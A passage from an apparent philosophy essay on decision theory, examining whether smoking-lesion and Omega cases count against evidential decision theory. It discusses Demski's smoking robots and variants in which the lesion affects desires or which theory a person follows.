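That reply seems right, and it weakens Heighn's case. If Omega installs EDT after heads because EDT one-boxes, the creature does deliberate, and its deliberation leads to the act for which Omega selected it. But nobody can pick a procedure from outside and submit it. Treutlein accepted this limit, saying that the problem isn't directly relevant to which theory a designer should install. We can therefore infer from the one-boxer's million where one-boxers are found, but not that installing a one-boxing procedure makes anyone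 richer. Similarly, a school that admits only rich children will have rich graduates, but parents can't make a child rich by sending her there. The one-boxer can answer that she already attends a school, rather than applying to one, and is about to find out which school it is.

### Lesions that survive the objection

The objection assumes that carriers and non-carriers give their decision procedure the same inputs and act on its output. If the lesion works through desires, the inputs differ. In the earlier example of the urge, a population in which everyone follows EDT reproduces the original table exactly, provided that smoking has a slight disadvantage for people without the urge. Everyone's beliefs are accurate, but the people who smoke do so by following EDT.

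Demski designed his smoking robots to answer the objection when the agent can't observe her desires. In equilibrium, every robot has accurate beliefs, but smoke-lovers smoke only one and a half times as often as the others, whereas the ratio in the original figures is nine to one. He has since said that the case may count against the robots' architecture more than against EDT, since one could refuse to build such robots. A lesion that overrides decisions also avoids the objection, because people can then make the same decision and act differently.

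The problem is less stable if the lesion influences which theory people follow. Suppose that 90% of carriers follow CDT and 10% follow EDT, and that these proportions are reversed among non-carriers. If CDT followers smoke and EDT followers refrain, the original figures are correct. But a woman who knows that she follows EDT can put her chance of having the lesion at 10%, whatever she does. Smoking is then worth $893,000 to her and refraining $892,000, so she smokes. Every other EDT follower who knows that she is one does the same, and the correlation between smoking and the lesion disappears. The lesion is still much rarer among EDT followers than among CDT followers, but that no longer gives anyone a reason to refrain.

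Refraining remains good news only if the lesion is linked to what a person's procedure recommends, and not just to which procedure it is. Only 10% of EDT's followers would be carriers because EDT recommends refraining, and 90% would have been if EDT had recommended smoking. This specification is consistent, and selection evaluation needs it. But a medical story with this structure would have to explain what predicts the results of people's reasoning and matches lesions to them. Omega can do this with its coin because it predicts what each creature will do, whereas a lesion, as Yudkowsky and Soares pointed out, contains no model of anyone.
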